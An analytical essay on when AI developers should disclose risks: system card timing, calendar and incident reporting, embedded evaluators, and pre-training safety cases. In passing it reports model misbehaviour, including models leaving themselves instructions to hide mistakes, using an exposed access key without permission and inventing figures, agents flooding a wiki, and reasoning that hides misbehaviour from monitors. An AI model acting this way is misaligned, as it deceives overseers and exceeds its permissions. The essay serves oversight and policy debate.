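A developer may change a model after publishing its card. Anthropic based the results in the Mythos Preview card on the final version of the model, except where it stated otherwise. If a law required every developer to publish its card 30 days before release, the developer could leave the finished model unused for a month, or keep improving it and release something the card no longer describes. A month is a long delay when the leading model typically holds the top place for 49 days. Some developers would probably start writing before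 they had finished testing, and their cards could lack important results, as the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card did.

The White House order of June 2026 already includes a kind of notice period, of up to 30 days, but the notice goes to the government. If developers had to give the public at least 30 days' notice, the Mythos Preview card would have met the requirement and OpenAI's first Astra warning would have missed it by three days. That warning would have met the 14 days that some in the industry wanted, but the confirmed rating came too late to meet even the shorter period.

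A fixed advance period is easier to defend for a short notice than for a full card. The developer could announce the model's expected risk level and the main reasons for it a few weeks before release, then publish the complete results on release day. OpenAI nearly did this with Astra, and had also announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. But the short notice wouldn't be much use unless it included any serious adverse findings by outside testers that the developer already had.

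### Risk before any release

The discussion so far depends on the assumption that the danger starts at release. METR is among those who argue that a model can do harm earlier, while its developer is still training, testing or using it. On this view, even a card published a month before release may be late.

The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence for publishing system cards before release or on a fixed schedule. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named played a key role in the attack alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. A rule that requires a card on release day would never have applied to that model.

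OpenAI now accepts much of this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August 2026, ties the breach and Astra's possible rating to the need for better safeguards at every stage of training. *Path to Astra* distinguishes two ways such a model could cause harm. A malicious person could misuse it, or the model could take unauthorised action by itself. The second can happen inside the company before the model has any customers, so OpenAI monitors during development as well as after release.

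Mythos Preview shows how long this earlier period can be. Anthropic was worried enough about an early version to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff began using it on 24 February, 42 days before the card came out and 105 days before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that early versions had taken some problematic actions, and that it had found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally. The review evidently did not catch everything, and outsiders heard about these problems six weeks after staff began using the model.

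Release day still matters, because release exposes far more people to a model and customers need a card when they start using it. Most customers couldn't do much with a report about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, but officials and network defenders could. That is roughly the thinking behind the confidential summaries of internal use that SB 53 requires.

### Reports tied to the calendar or to an incident

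A developer that reports at regular intervals can't postpone the report by postponing a release or calling the release experimental. Under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports that cover its models together. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publicly explain how the new model changes the analysis.

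Outside reviewers can plan around such a schedule. METR reviewed several of the Risk Reports in the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But a reader may have to piece together the case for a model from two documents with different dates, as with Opus 5.5. The rule about more capable models, as Anthropic describes it in the Mythos Preview card, applies when the company releases a model, so a much stronger model that only staff were using could wait for the next scheduled report.

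The EU Code's six-monthly updates have different weaknesses. They are confidential, and they are slow for the current market. If developers replace models as quickly as OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, a model could have two successors before its first update. Each new model needs its own report anyway, so the updates are mostly useful for older models still in use.

#### OpenAI's deadlines for incidents

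Developers can also set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a procedure for reporting later ones, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. More complicated cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. An employee who thinks managers were wrong to keep a case private can appeal to senior leadership.

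The first six cases missed those targets by a wide margin. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered them. In a case discovered on 9 August, an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into its own task summaries. OpenAI made it public 38 days later, or 27 business days. A case discovered on 9 July, in which models being trained for the GPT-5.6 series left themselves instructions to hide mistakes, took 69 days. Several discovered on 25 May took 114 days. In one of these, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then invented the earnings figures it had failed to find. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had also reported incidents months afterwards.

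OpenAI may report an incident even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This low threshold makes the procedure a better early warning than most legal reporting duties, though OpenAI cautions that the six reports don't show how often its models behave this way. The company may also publish an initial notice before it has finished investigating, so corrections are likely.

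The law leaves much of this uncovered. Earlier in September OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had filled a dormant wiki with their own posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident does not fit cleanly into any category of serious breach or harm for which the EU Code sets deadlines. Even when an incident does fit, the company reports it to officials, not to the public. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover such events either. He wanted legislators to expand those laws, because a company can abandon a voluntary procedure at any time.

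### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In principle this avoids the argument about when to publish system cards, because evaluators who are there throughout can see a problem during training, months before anyone writes a card.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's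 architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the cuts.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while a middle tier sees more and can publish without permission. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie. The objection is reasonable, because a firm that does business with a developer has a reason to judge it leniently.

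In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the step but says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and miss things in the areas they never reached. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the same announcement the best news he had seen all week.

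#### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI gave each of its four embedded assessors a limited assignment. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role sounds a lot like contract work.

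Like Mowshowitz, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, thinks this falls short of Altman's promise. Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

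Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, but staff may be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

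Embedded evaluators don't replace publication either. After OpenAI gave chosen investigators six days of supervised access to study the Hugging Face breach, Representative Casar's office objected that this "is not public release". Access also depends on the company's goodwill, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) used the breach to argue for mandatory independent audits. The strongest point in favour of embedded evaluation is that evaluators can explain publicly what they could and couldn't examine, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential.

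### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September would set an earlier deadline than any of these. Before continuing a frontier training run, a developer would have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as complementing these safety cases.

Such an argument might include claims like the four Apollo has been assigned to test: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use is much less reassuring if a model can plan without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

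That claim may be getting harder to defend. Fortune reports that OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. An honest safety case would have to include that result, and someone with the power to stop the run would have to read it before training continued.
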